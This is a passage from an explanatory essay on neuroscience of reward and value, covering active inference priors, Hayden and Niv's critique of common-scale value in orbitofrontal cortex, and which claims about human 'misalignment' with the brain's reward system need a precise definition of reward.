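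The equation does not specify where p\* comes from. Sweeney and colleagues treat it as fixed from outside. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write that researchers have hardly examined how it should be chosen, and that many simply use the task's reward signal. The choice mattered in their simulations, where agents with intermediate goals reached their destination more successfully but learned less about their surroundings.

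Suppose the newcomer finds only dry rolls for a month. If p\* is fixed, it still gives the good roll a probability of 0.9975, although the newcomer would now expect a dry one. A fixed p\* is therefore a preference written as a probability, not an expectation in the ordinary sense. If p\* instead follows experience, as in the car simulation, a month of dry rolls should make the newcomer prefer dry rolls.

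The salt experiment is evidence against the second option, because the rats approached the salt lever although they had only ever experienced salt as unpleasant. Active inference can explain this by adding an innate expectation about sodium, but that expectation plays the same role as an innate reward function. Whatever we call it, researchers still have to find out which brain activity represents it and whether learning changes it.

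### Choosing without assigning values

Many neuroscientists believe that people choose between an apple and an orange by giving each a number on a common scale and comparing the numbers. Most researchers place this scale in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain normally makes choices this way. In reinforcement learning notation, their doubt concerns r, the worth of a single item, not V, the prediction of all future reward.

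People can often choose without such numbers. Someone looking for a flat can compare rents first, and compare neighbourhoods only if the rents are similar. Rules like this can lead people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which would be impossible if they ranked the options on a single scale.

The brain recordings are also less clear than they seem. In one early study, neurons responded more strongly to an option when it was paired with a worse one than when paired with a better one. Such neurons may reflect a comparison the brain has already made. Other neurons in the region fire less for better options, and most show no relationship to value. When an experiment has few options, neurons that only encode which option is present could produce this pattern by chance.

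Hayden and Niv also describe what they call the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". To show that a neuron signals value and not just preference, researchers would need a case where the two differ. But they measure value by observing preferences, so they have no independent measure of value that could reveal a difference. Collman made nearly the same complaint about in-the-moment reward.

Hayden and Niv suggest two ways to test whether neurons use a common scale. If neurons do use one, their response to two unfamiliar offers of 0.1 ml of juice together should match their response to a single offer of 0.2 ml. Their response should also stay the same when researchers change a preference without changing the worth of the juice. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had run the first test. In existing studies relevant to the second, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex did change with such preferences.

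Their alternative is that the brain learns directly what to do. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A program that learns this way might end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four actions. It behaves perfectly, but nobody could tell from these strengths that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

A 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues fits this account. People learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to choose the one that sometimes lost, which had been the right choice in its own pair but was clearly worth less.

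This is a good argument against a particular kind of number in the brain, but it does not show that the brain can do without reward. In the best-known program of this type, one part still calculates reward prediction errors and uses them to train the part that acts. Hayden and Niv accept that adding up different rewards requires some common scale, though not one that obeys all the rules economists expect of value.

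Their relativity problem is also less serious for reward than for value, because researchers can identify a reward signal by what the animal learns from it as well as by what the animal prefers. For example, researchers can measure how brainstem neurons respond to sugar in the gut separately from the effect on later learning.

### Which claims about misalignment need a crisp definition

Some claims about inner misalignment in people need a crisp definition of human reward, as Collman thought, and others do not, as Turner thought.

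| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they pursue other things | No definition of reward in the brain |
| Innate feedback trains people, who come to want things other than the feedback | At least one signal that scores outcomes |
| A child wants a sugarless lollipop that the sugar circuit would not score | The rule that this circuit follows |
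| People who refuse an electrode are misaligned with their reward system | An agreed objective for that system |
| Someone is misaligned with their reward system as a whole | A way to combine all its signals |
| One person is more misaligned than another | A common numerical scale |

The first two claims are enough to support most of Pope and Turner's argument. Turner's claim about the electrode, however, holds only if the system's objective is its own activation. If the sugar circuit's objective is instead to get a hungry child to eat, a child who refuses the electrode and eats lunch meets that objective.

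Even a complete map of the brain's reward signals would not meet Collman's own standard for misalignment, because what a person would eventually learn to maximise also depends on what they try and for how long.

Pope and Turner also hoped that researchers could give an AI system human values by recreating the important part of how people acquire them. How precisely researchers would need to know the brain's reward signals depends on how easily this process goes wrong. Turner thinks it is fairly robust. He imagines a person and a version of that person who grew up with the innate rewards for small fluffy animals and scuttling spiders swapped. He expects the two would mostly get along, perhaps by agreeing to fill different parts of the galaxy with bunnies and spiders. Collman worried that similar evolutionary pressures could produce many sets of values that aid survival about equally well,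 and that pursuing one set as far as possible could leave very little of what matters under another. A rough list of human reward signals might be enough if Turner is right, but a small mistake in the list could matter a great deal if Collman is.
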